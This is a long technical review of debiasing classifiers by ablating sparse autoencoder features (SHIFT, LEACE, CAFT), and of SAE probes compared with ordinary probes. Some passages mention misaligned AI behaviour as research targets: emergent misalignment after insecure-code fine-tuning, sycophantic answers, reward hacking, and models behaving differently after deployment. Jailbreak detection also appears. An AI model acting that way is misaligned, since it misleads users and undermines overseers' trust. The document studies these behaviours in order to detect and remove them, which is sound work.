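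In one version of their SCR test, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They showed the model the five passages from a sample of web text that activated a feature most strongly and the five tokens the feature promoted most. The model then rated the feature's relation to each of several named concepts from 0 to 4. Its agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If both judges had called half the features gender-related, a kappa of 0.44 would mean that they agreed on 72 percent of them.

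Karvonen and colleagues regard anything above 0.4 as reasonable, but these figures may be too high. They refined the prompt by comparing the model's ratings with 60 hand-labelled examples, and they don't mention a separate set for the final measurement. They also found that the model often gave a 0 to features that were related to a concept, so they counted any score of 1 or more as related. *SAEBench* later dropped the language-model judge because of its cost and possible bias.

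More recent studies report better agreement, but on different questions. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), two people judged whether 191 generated texts showed the effect a feature was supposed to have, and their kappa was 0.85. Two annotators in *From Input to Output* (2026) reached 0.83 on whether interpretations of 40 features were plausible, but 0.58 when they had to choose a relation label. In *C²R* (2026), people and GPT-5-mini predicted features' activity from labels, and their predictions matched 97.3 percent of the time, although the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. All three studies measured agreement about what features do, and people who agree on that could still disagree completely about which features a profession classifier may use.

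*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) addresses relevance more directly. It audits criteria that predict people's preferences, including 68 known nuisances. Statistical tests flagged only 6 of the 68, while a blind audit of what the criteria meant labelled them incidental. This supports SHIFT's reliance on meaning over statistics, but the criteria were already in words, so nobody had to name a feature first.

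### Crowd workers as judges

People were switching off features of text classifiers before SAEs. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) trained small convolutional networks with 30 features just before the output. For each feature, they made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowd workers saw each cloud and chose the class it suggested, or answered that it could be either. If the majority didn't choose the class that the network's weights assigned to the feature, the researchers disabled the feature and retrained the output layer.

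One task was to distinguish surgeons from nurses in the same collection of biographies that Marks and colleagues later used. The researchers told workers not to treat gendered terms as evidence for either class. Based on the workers' votes, they disabled an average of 11.33 features per network across three networks. They measured bias by how far the error rates for each gender differed from the overall rate. This measure fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives.

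The workers had kept features for phrases like "she supervises nursing students" because such phrases suggest a nurse. A single annotator then reviewed the clouds again and disabled every feature with gendered terms among its main phrases. This raised the average number of disabled features only to 12 but reduced the bias further. The F1 score fell from 0.950 to 0.933.

The other task was to detect abusive language, using training data in which texts about women were disproportionately abusive. The workers' votes disabled 12 of the 30 features, and gender bias rose on both the original dataset and a second one. Removing only the obvious features can therefore leave a classifier more biased than removing none. The workers had again kept mixed features, such as one for "these girls are terrible". Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues don't explain the rise in bias, but the retrained output layer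 may have relied more on the mixed features once others were gone. The stricter rule disabled 18 features and reduced the bias on nearly every measure, but it lowered F1 by 4 percent on the first dataset and 1 percent on the second.

A third experiment gives some evidence on whether judges can spot a spurious concept that nobody has named for them, a question SHIFT left open. Networks trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism had learned the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Gregg. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues don't mention warning the workers about names. The workers' votes disabled an average of 14.33 features. F1 then rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from another source, where the names were useless, but fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts. Names are about as easy to recognise as pronouns, so this doesn't show that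 judges would notice a subtler shortcut.

### What makes a concept spurious

A concept may be spurious because its link to the label will not hold where people use the classifier. The posters' names are one example. Another comes from clothing reviews, where one feature responded to phrases like "my 3 year old son loves this". Such phrases are good evidence that a parent likes a garment, but they are little help in judging music reviews. After six features were disabled in that task based on the workers' votes, average F1 rose slightly on three other kinds of reviews. Someone who only wanted to classify clothing reviews would have had less reason to disable those features.

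A hiring tool should not use gender, even though gender predicts profession in the population and the link may hold for years. A female surgeon's chances shouldn't depend on how many other surgeons are women. The same feature would be proper in a program that works out whom "she" refers to. Anyone judging whether a feature is spurious therefore needs to know what the classifier will be used for, as well as the names of its classes.

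Ravuru and Srivastava can avoid this judgement when some texts contain a cue but have a label that contradicts it, because they can check whether the classifier still follows the cue there. The ambiguous set has no such texts for gender, so someone has to decide based on their understanding of the task, which may itself be unsettled. Dugan and colleagues, for example, are unsure whether formatting habits are spurious in a detector of AI-written text, and leave the choice to whoever runs it.

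The "women's health" feature is harder to judge than any of these. Working in that field is real evidence that someone is a nurse, and the feature would help a male midwife as much as a female one with the same biography. But if male nurses are less likely to work in the field, keeping the feature will raise accuracy more for women than for men. The judge has to decide whether treating identical biographies alike matters more than being equally accurate for both sexes, and inspecting the feature more closely will not settle that.

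### A feature for both "she" and nursing

Suppose the passages that most strongly activate a feature contain both "she" and nursing vocabulary. The feature might respond to either one, or only to the two together. Even if it responds only to nursing vocabulary, "she" could appear in these passages because most nurses in the corpus are women. Four short test texts can distinguish these cases.

| Test text | Responds to either | Responds only to both together | Responds to nursing |
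|---|---|---|---|
| A female nurse | Active | Active | Active |
| A male nurse | Active | Inactive | Active |
| A female lawyer | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A male lawyer | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

A feature that responds only to nursing can stay. If a feature responds to either nursing or being a woman, keeping it pushes the classifier towards predicting "nurse" for every woman, while ablating it removes some evidence of nursing for everyone.

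The harm from a feature that fires only on female nurses is harder to notice, because the feature never affects female professors. Suppose the classifier predicts "nurse" when its output is above zero, and the other features give a typical nurse −1. If this feature adds 2, a female nurse gets 1 and a male nurse with the same experience gets −1, so the classifier misclassifies only the man. Ablating the feature leaves both at −1, so the classifier treats them equally but misclassifies both until somebody retrains the head or adjusts its constant.

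### When in doubt

Some features will remain doubtful after all these tests. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is spurious, $K$ the cost of keeping it if it is, and $R$ the cost of removing it if it is not. Ablating has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{R}{R + K}.$$

If keeping a gender feature is nine times as bad as losing a profession feature, the judge should ablate any feature with more than a 10 percent chance of being about gender.

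If the judge ablates every doubtful feature, the classifier keeps only features the judge can connect to the task, much as a concept bottleneck model uses only concepts its makers chose in advance. This policy can remove a spurious concept that nobody has recognised, because the judge only has to see no connection between the feature and the task. If the judge instead keeps doubtful features, ablation removes only those the judge recognises as spurious, much like deleting a list of gendered words, so it offers little protection against a spurious concept that nobody expected.

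Researchers have both kept and removed features they could not interpret. Marks and colleagues left the start-of-text features in the Gemma classifier. In the version of SCR closest to SHIFT, Karvonen and colleagues ablate every shortlisted feature that the language model rates as unrelated to the intended concept, and they instruct the model to give that rating to any feature without a coherent description. But a score of 1 for the intended concept is enough to keep a feature, so their rule removes uninterpretable features and tends to keep mixed ones. The results of *FIND* suggest that mixed features are more dangerous than uninterpretable ones.

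Ablating doubtful features can harm a classifier even when they look useless. In another of the *FIND* experiments, disabling the ten features that workers had rated least relevant slightly improved a classifier of restaurant reviews but slightly harmed a classifier of product categories. The judge can detect such harm on held-out ambiguous data and restore some of the features, but can't detect a gender feature kept by mistake this way, because it does no harm on that data.

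## Ablating features and retraining

Once a judge has rejected some features, the classifier has to run without them. Marks and colleagues set each rejected feature's strength to zero. Mean ablation instead sets it to $\mu_i$, the feature's average strength over some set of texts:

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in R} \big(f_i(x) - \mu_i\big)\,v_i.$$

With either zero or mean ablation, the feature's strength no longer varies from text to text, so it carries no information about the person in the biography. On tokens where the feature is inactive, zero ablation changes nothing, while mean ablation adds a little of the feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that mean ablation shifted a score read from a prompt's last token even when the feature was inactive on that token. Zero is a natural value for an SAE feature because the feature is off on most tokens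 anyway. Neurons have no such natural value, which is one reason to use the average for them.

At the layer that the head reads, the choice between zero and mean ablation affects only the constant term. A mean-ablated feature adds $\mu_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$ to every biography's output, and a zero-ablated one adds nothing. Retraining the head compensates for this difference, but without retraining it can matter a great deal. For instance, mean ablation of the invented punctuation feature would avoid nearly all the errors that zero ablation causes.

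The effects of ablating a feature in an earlier layer are harder to predict, because every later layer computes its activations from the altered ones. Ablating "she" at the embeddings also weakens any later feature that depends on it. But a later layer may rebuild the gender signal from a first name or from "mother", which is one reason to ablate gender features at several depths.

The reconstruction error normally stays in place. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the language models on subject-verb agreement, and we would learn little about the rejected features from a classifier damaged that badly. However, keeping the error also keeps any part of a gender signal that the encoder misses.

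A classifier head that reads feature strengths directly does not seem to need the reconstruction error to predict profession. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* set the gender features to zero and trained a head on the remaining strengths, without rebuilding the activation. Profession accuracy was 94.2 percent on Pythia-70M and 95.1 percent on Gemma-2-2B, slightly above the paper's figures for SHIFT with retraining. Removing the error at the head's own layer is also safer than removing it earlier, because no later layers depend on it.

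### Projection and linear erasure

A projection removes everything that lies along a direction, whether or not the encoder detected it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v.$$

Suppose "she" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and nursing has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. A female nurse's activation, with both present at strength 1, is $(1.6, 0.8)$. Perfect ablation of the "she" feature leaves $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is the activation of a male nurse. If the encoder detects only 0.7 of "she", ablation leaves $(0.9, 0.8)$, and a classifier head can still distinguish the two nurses. Projecting out the "she" direction gives $(0, 0.8)$ for both. This removes the gender signal even when the encoder is inaccurate, but it also removes part of the nursing signal, which accurate ablation would keep.

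Both methods take their directions from the SAE. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, instead calculate what to remove from labels for the concept. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a concept, as measured by any convex loss, exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves this with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

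$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, and $W$ rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this removes at most one direction (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026).

LEACE cannot remove gender and keep profession when fitted on the ambiguous set, because the gender labels there are also the profession labels. Making the average activations for men and women equal would also make them equal for professors and nurses, so a new linear head could not learn to distinguish the professions. SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between activations and the task label, doesn't help because it would have to preserve and remove the same covariance. Fitting LEACE on other biographies with gender labels could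 avoid this, but it requires the kind of data that SHIFT was designed to do without.

Erasure can also go wrong when the correlation is strong but not perfect. Suppose a collection is half nurses and half professors, women make up 90 percent of the nurses and 10 percent of the professors, and some score is higher by $D$ for nurses and by $g$ for women. Relative to male professors, the average score is $0.9D + g$ for women and $0.1D$ for men, so the two are equal only if $g = -0.8D$. Once erasure makes the averages equal, any score that still separates the professions must also separate women from men within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each class of the task.

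Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the full collection of biographies, using activations from BERT. To measure bias, they took the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions, and combined the gaps for each profession as a root mean square. Erasing gender reduced this measure from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. They then refitted the profession classifier on the erased activations. Accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but bias rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the reduction.

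### What retraining tests

SHIFT's optional last step runs the same risk because it trains a new head on the ambiguous set, where gender still predicts every label. If gender were still easy to read from the ablated activations, the new head would probably learn to use it. Yet the retrained heads' gender accuracy was 52.0 percent on Pythia and 52.4 percent on Gemma, close to the 50 percent expected from a head that ignores gender. The ablation must therefore have removed much of the gender signal. The retrained heads are better evidence of this than the result before retraining, which shows only how much gender signal the old head could use.

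A simple model gives an idea of how much could remain. Suppose the activations contain a profession score and a gender score, independent of each other and normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 1. Let $p$ be the distance between the average nurse and the average professor on the profession score, and $g$ the distance between the average woman and the average man on the gender score. The best linear head for the ambiguous set weights the two scores in proportion to $p$ and $g$. Its profession accuracy is

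$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{p^2+g^2}}{2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{p^2-g^2}{2\sqrt{p^2+g^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first expression is for male professors and female nurses, and the second for female professors and male nurses. The original Pythia classifier scored 99.3 and 24.5 percent on these halves of the balanced set, which gives $p \approx 2.9$ and $g \approx 3.9$. A head that used only the profession score would then reach 93.0 percent, and the oracle did score 93.0, so the model seems reasonable despite its simplicity.

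The table shows what the model predicts if ablation shrinks $g$ and leaves $p$ unchanged.

| Gender separation left | Gender accuracy of the retrained profession head | Accuracy of a new classifier trained to predict gender |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 97% |
| Half | 60% | 84% |
| A quarter | 52% | 69% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

By this estimate, SHIFT removed about three quarters of the gender separation on Pythia and about two thirds on Gemma. The remaining separation has little effect on the head's predictions because profession is now a much stronger cue, but someone trying to recover gender from the activations could still do clearly better than chance. These figures are rough, partly because Marks and colleagues trained the head for only one epoch (one pass through the data), so its weights may be some way from optimal.

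Training a gender classifier on the ablated activations, using texts in which gender and profession vary independently, would directly test whether the activations still encode gender. Marks and colleagues report only how well the profession classifier's predictions match gender. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* describes its gender column as measuring how well gender can be predicted from the representation, but its Pythia figures for SHIFT are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, so the figures do not support that description.

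### How Gemma recovered

On Gemma, profession accuracy was 76.0 percent after ablation and 95.0 percent after retraining. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. Profession accuracy rose with retraining from 72.8 to 94.2 percent on Gemma-2-2B and from 77.1 to 96.0 percent on Gemma-2-9B, while gender accuracy stayed within three points of 50 percent throughout.

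The judges had rejected 43 of the 46 shortlisted features, so ablation removed most of what the old head relied on. Part of the lost accuracy was probably due to the head's constant term being wrong after ablation, since the ablated classifier put far too many people into one profession. If the outputs within each profession were roughly normal and equally spread, adjusting that term alone would have raised accuracy to about 90 percent.

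The rest of the recovery required new weights. Three features can hardly account for all of it, so the retrained head probably draws on features that had scored too low for the shortlist, or on the reconstruction error. The original training gave these little weight because gender and a few other cues fit the training labels well enough to bring the loss close to zero. Ablation raised the loss again, and retraining then increased the weights on whatever else predicted the labels.

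That is good if the new weights are on "hospital" and "dissertation", but the people who approved the classifier had read the list for the old head. For example, the old head ignored the invented maiden-name feature. If a retrained head gave it a weight of 2.0, its score would rise from zero to $2.0 \times (0.30 - 0.01) = 0.58$, about the same as the "hospital" feature's. It would then belong on the shortlist, and a judge would want to reject it.

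### Listing the features again

Anyone who retrains the head should then recalculate the attribution scores with the new weights, keeping the ablations in place, and examine any features that newly pass the cutoff. At the head's own layer, recalculating the scores takes only one multiplication per feature. If another spurious feature appears, they should ablate it, retrain the head and check the scores again.

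Marks and colleagues do not report doing this. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* also used a single list, and states that retraining does not change the search for features. In both studies, the balanced set showed that the retrained classifier worked well, so a second list was not needed for that purpose. Someone without a balanced set would not have this evidence.

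The closest example of listing a classifier's important features again after retraining comes from image models that use concept bottlenecks instead of SAEs. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. People removed the background concepts from a classifier's list, and the researchers retrained it on the same pictures. Before this, the five most important concepts for land birds included "forest" and "tree". Afterwards, both were gone, but another background concept, "bamboo", had joined the top five.

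Across sessions with six people, this classifier's worst-group accuracy averaged 25.8 percent originally, 13.9 percent after concepts were removed, and 33.2 percent after ordinary retraining. Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, reached 51.9 percent, although results varied widely between sessions. CBDebug gives more weight to pictures in which the removed concepts conflict with the label, and pastes removed concepts into some of the other pictures.

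CBDebug's weighting would have no effect on the ambiguous set of biographies. It compares how common each combination of concept and label is in the real data with how common it would be if the labels were shuffled. Male professors and female nurses each make up half of this set, and shuffling would reduce each group to a quarter, so every real biography would get the same weight. Pasting might help, since the equivalent for text would be to swap the pronouns in some biographies.

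### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT retrains only a linear head. Fine-tuning also changes the language model's own weights, so training has many more ways to bring a spurious concept back. For this case, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, developed a method they call CAFT. They project the unwanted directions out of the activations at every step of fine-tuning:

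$$h' = (I - VV^{\top})\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (I - VV^{\top})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h'}.$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the unwanted directions. The left equation removes those directions from the activation $h$. The right equation follows from the left, so training provides no signal for changing $h$ along them. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the ablation.

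This can work for a linear head because each training step changes the head's weights by a multiple of the activations it reads. Projected activations have no component along the unwanted directions, so the weights along those directions never change. If those weights start at zero, the trained head will ignore the concept even without the projection. SHIFT does not guarantee this, and its ablations stay in place whenever the classifier runs.

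Casademunt and colleagues found their directions in two ways. First, they fine-tuned the model normally, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. They interpreted each component by reading examples at both of its extremes. Second, they ranked SAE features by several methods and read the texts that most strongly activated the top ones. Both approaches used only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts.

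Two of the tasks had a spurious correlation in all of the training data. In the gender task, the model must complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, regardless of the association between gender and profession. In the double multiple-choice task, the prompt contains two questions on different topics, such as sports and sentiment, each with its own answers, and the model must answer only one. The test sets reversed the correlation. This is harsher than using a balanced set, because a model that relies entirely on the spurious cue gets every answer wrong instead of half.

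Ordinary fine-tuning led to the wrong behaviour on the gender task and in most of the double multiple-choice settings. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0 to near 100 percent in some cases. An earlier workshop paper that used only SAE features, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), reports that ablation eliminated the spurious correlation on the gender task but succeeded in only 10 of the 16 double multiple-choice settings. CAFT failed, for example, when a question about subject-verb agreement was paired with one about pronouns, two grammatical topics for which Casademunt and colleagues had trouble isolating separate features. Gender may therefore be an unusually easy concept to remove, both here and in SHIFT.

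SAE features worked better than principal components on both tasks. Principal components worked better on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT with principal components reduced the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in one model and 6 in another. Components and features chosen by interpreting them reduced misalignment more than top-ranked or random ones did. The SHIFT experiment did not include such a comparison.

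It is not entirely clear why CAFT works. A commenter on *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* objected that projecting to zero may push the model towards or away from the unwanted behaviour, which changes what it needs to learn. The researchers then separated the effect on activations from the effect on gradients. In one of the two models, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as the full method. In the other, changing only the activations had no effect, and blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit.

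*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which removing a concept and suppressing it had opposite effects. Projecting out a "persona" direction throughout full fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 percent. Pushing activations away from that direction during training raised it from about 24 to 51 percent.

Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still learn the unwanted rule despite the projection, or learn another one that nobody ablated. The fine-tuned model therefore needs a second inspection as much as a retrained head does.

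### Signs that an ablation has failed

Some failures can be found without a balanced set, for example by comparing the effect of ablation on texts that contain the concept with its effect on texts that don't. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) made a similar comparison for a chest X-ray model suspected of relying on annotations in the images. Switching off three attention heads changed the prediction for 9.8 percent of the images with the spurious signal and 11.7 percent of normal ones. The signal was apparently spread over more components than those three heads.

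Another check is to ablate random sets of features that are active about as often and as strongly as the rejected ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used 20 such sets per experiment. This is a stricter control than the random features in the SHIFT experiment.

| Sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The loss on ambiguous data hardly changes after ablation | The features had little influence, or near-duplicates or the reconstruction error carry the same concept |
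| Predictions change as often on texts without the concept as on texts with it | The labels are wrong, or the concept mainly reaches the output by other routes |
| Matched random features do as much damage | The ablation disturbs the model in general |
| Nearly all the new errors are in one class | The head's constant no longer fits |
| Retraining does not restore accuracy on ambiguous data | The ablation also removed the intended concept, perhaps through mixed features |
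| The rejected concept reappears on the second list | Features below the first cutoff also carried it |
| A different irrelevant concept appears on the second list | Training has replaced one shortcut with another |

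## Comparison with simpler methods

Someone who suspects that the biography classifier relies on "he" and "she" could delete those words and retrain it. In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025), Tim Hua did this on Pythia-70M and matched SHIFT's accuracy without an SAE. Hua also tested which of the ablated features SHIFT needed.

### Deleting gendered words

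Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated come directly after the embeddings, where an activation depends only on the token itself. Hua ablated only those ten, then only the other 45. For the deletion test, Hua removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies and trained a new head on the ambiguous set. The table compares the results with SHIFT's, in percent on the balanced set.

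| Method | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, all 55 features | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 features | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Words deleted, head on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Words deleted, head on layer 4 | 86.5 | not given |

The original classifier scored 61.9 percent on profession. Relative to that score, ablating the ten embedding features gave 89 percent of the improvement from ablating all 55, and ablating the other 45 gave 83 percent. These shares add up to 172 percent because many of the later features respond to the same pronouns and names.

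Hua concludes that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT, because SAEs whose features detected only particular words would have passed. Hua stresses that this criticizes the dataset and doesn't show that SHIFT is a bad method.

The deletion result depends on the layer. With the head on layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had put theirs, deletion scored 6.6 points below SHIFT with retraining, probably because the later layers rebuild a gender signal from the remaining clues. Hua doesn't explain the choice of layer 1. Marks and colleagues chose their layer by accuracy on held-out ambiguous biographies. That method might not have led to layer 1, because any leftover gender signal raises accuracy on that data. Word deletion may therefore have benefited from a choice that nobody could make without a balanced set.

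Hua also trained heads directly on the embeddings of a different model, averaged over each biography. Such a head computes

$$w\cdot\bar{x}+c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w\cdot e_t + c,$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. In effect, each word adds a fixed amount to the output regardless of the words around it, so the head is a weighted word count. Trained on ambiguous biographies without gendered words, it reached 92.7 percent on the balanced set. So single words are enough to identify the profession too, and the task hardly needs a language model. Oddly, a head trained on balanced biographies reached only 89 percent in the same experiment. Differences of a few points between single runs probably mean little here, including the 0.6 points between deletion and SHIFT.

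### Marks's reply

Marks agreed with the main criticism in the comments, accepting that SHIFT does not outperform simpler methods on the biographies. Marks distinguished this from whether the method works as intended. Ablation might have left enough of the gender signal for the classifier to go on using it, but that didn't happen.

Marks calls it a bit shaky to defend SHIFT on the grounds that word deletion is bound to fail on some other tasks where there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail. SHIFT may have worked here only because ablating gender features amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever deletion fails. Marks considers the results without embedding features, including those on Gemma, only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally. That seems right, since a feature in a later layer can also respond to single words.

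Marks adds, as a minor point, that SHIFT can expose a spurious correlation nobody has noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete. In another discussion, Marks was less sure that interpretability is useful for such discoveries and put more weight on being able to remove a known correlation without labelled data that isolate gender. Marks knew of only one other technique that could do this, the concept bottleneck. But deleting words can also do it, at least on the biographies.

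The argument is stronger for concepts that no list of words captures. Marks gives the example of a model that might be telling people either the answer it thinks is correct or the answer they think is correct. It could use the same words in both cases. Data that separate the two might be hard to collect, because people would need to know when their own answer was wrong.

### Confounds that are not single words

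Marks suggested the Amazon reviews in the SCR test, where sentiment is correlated with product category, as a better comparison. Karvonen and colleagues report that their findings about SAEs also held on this dataset, but they did not compare ablation with deleting words. Sentiment is harder to delete than gender because thousands of words express it, and phrases such as "not bad" express approval using words that each suggest disapproval on their own. But individual words such as "disappointing" and "love" would still reveal much of the sentiment, so the reviews are only a partial test.

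In the double multiple-choice task of Casademunt and colleagues, the spurious cue was the topic of a question rather than a single word. Their partial success is some evidence that ablating features can remove more than single-word cues, though it comes from a generative model whose weights were changing, not from a classifier with a fixed list of features.

A dataset with a more abstract confound doesn't guarantee that the features are abstract. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) finds that features can appear to represent reasoning because they respond to words common in reasoning texts, such as "wait". Such a feature could still be useful for changing a model's behaviour, but someone who ablated it to remove reasoning might remove only the model's representation of "wait".

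One precaution that takes little compute would be to train a word-count classifier to predict the spurious concept on texts where that concept is independent of the intended one. If the classifier does well, as it would for gender in the biographies, deleting words is a plausible alternative to SHIFT. If it scores no better than chance and ablation still works, SHIFT must be removing something other than single words.

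Hua proposes several tests closer to safety problems. One is to use SHIFT to improve a classifier that detects deception from a model's activations. Hua would regard success as conclusive proof that the method is useful. Another is to find the features behind a reward model's scores and ablate those that reward flattery. A third is to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers have trained to exploit their reward or to behave differently after deployment. Hua wants each test to compare SHIFT with simpler methods, and would prefer that SHIFT beat them by enough to justify training SAEs.

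### SAE probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison of SAEs with ordinary classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 two-class tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they trained probes, small classifiers that detect a concept from a language model's activations, here the activation on the last token. Most experiments used Gemma-2-9B.

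An SAE probe takes feature strengths as input instead of the activation. Kantamneni and colleagues selected the $k$ features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, with $k$ set to 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this probe with five methods that use the activation directly, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network.

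To test whether SAE probes would help in practice, they chose the method with the best validation score for each task and measured its AUC on test data. They did this first with only the five rival methods, then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. A method can score best on validation data by luck, so having more methods to choose from does not always help.

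Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of three conditions where data were poor, although they had expected SAEs to help there. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class up to nineteen times as common as the other, and flipped up to half the labels.

The researchers also examined eight tasks in which the kind of text changed between training and testing, the condition most relevant to SHIFT. Ordinary logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, with French translations as the test. A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers tried the phrase in other languages, the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. The feature detected an English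 phrase, much as the embedding features in the biographies detect "she".

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something close to SHIFT on three of these tasks. They had a language model, o1, rank the top eight features by relevance from their descriptions, with instructions to put spurious ones last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on changed text by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. On the third task, identifying politicians, all eight features seemed to be necessary. The gains were small compared with the drop caused by the change of text, and they conclude that spurious features were not the main problem. This limits what the result implies for the biographies, where a spurious concept clearly was the main problem.

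How well SAE probes compare depends heavily on which other probes are included. When SAE probes could use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6 percent of the tasks tested, up from 2.2 percent, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. After Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent.

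### Finding faults in datasets

SAE features did reveal problems in the data. In one task, probes had to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. A feature active mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the last token of each text and found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and people's more often in a space. A probe could therefore score well on this dataset without learning anything about how ChatGPT or people write.

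They then checked whether an ordinary probe could have revealed the same thing. They ran the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at the tokens where its output was highest, which is how people read an SAE feature. Those tokens were also punctuation.

The other case was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels were indeed ungrammatical. Logistic regression could also find such sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label for 25 percent of them. Some of these differences may be the models' mistakes, since an earlier check with native speakers found only 13 percent disagreement.

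The single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with wrong labels. The two were about equally accurate on the whole test set, so the feature must have been less accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with correct labels. The feature is probably better at finding errors because it wasn't trained on those labels. Logistic regression partly learns to reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

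The researchers first found both faults through SAE features, and they already knew the answer when they tried the ordinary probe. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say that using SAEs was considerably easier in practice, partly because websites for browsing features already existed. They also suspect that their ordinary probe would miss a spurious concept that was only the second or third most important.

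Suppose, for example, that a profession head's output rises by 6 on "she", by 5 on "hospital" and by 1 on one website's boilerplate. Someone who reads the hundred tokens with the highest outputs will see "she" and perhaps "hospital", but never the boilerplate. If an SAE has a feature for the boilerplate and that feature passes the cutoff, it appears on its own line in the list.

The dominant concept in the original biography classifier was gender, so reading the head's output on general text would probably have revealed the problem without an SAE. This experiment would have been easy to add because the head already existed.

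### Detecting harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of probe on one practical task, detecting harmful user requests to a chat model. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous prompt.

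An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUC above 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Smith and colleagues had expected the SAE probes to generalize better than the linear probe, because a probe that used only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

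They now doubt that reasoning. If an SAE represents the accidental patterns as well as it represents harmful intent, nothing in particular makes a probe trained on its features use harmful intent instead. The ambiguous biographies are an extreme case, since a sparse probe could fit them with a single feature for "she". SHIFT avoids this problem by having a person choose among the features. Marks objected to the DeepMind experiment on similar grounds, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better, and that having a person accept or reject features by their meaning would be a fair test of interpretability.

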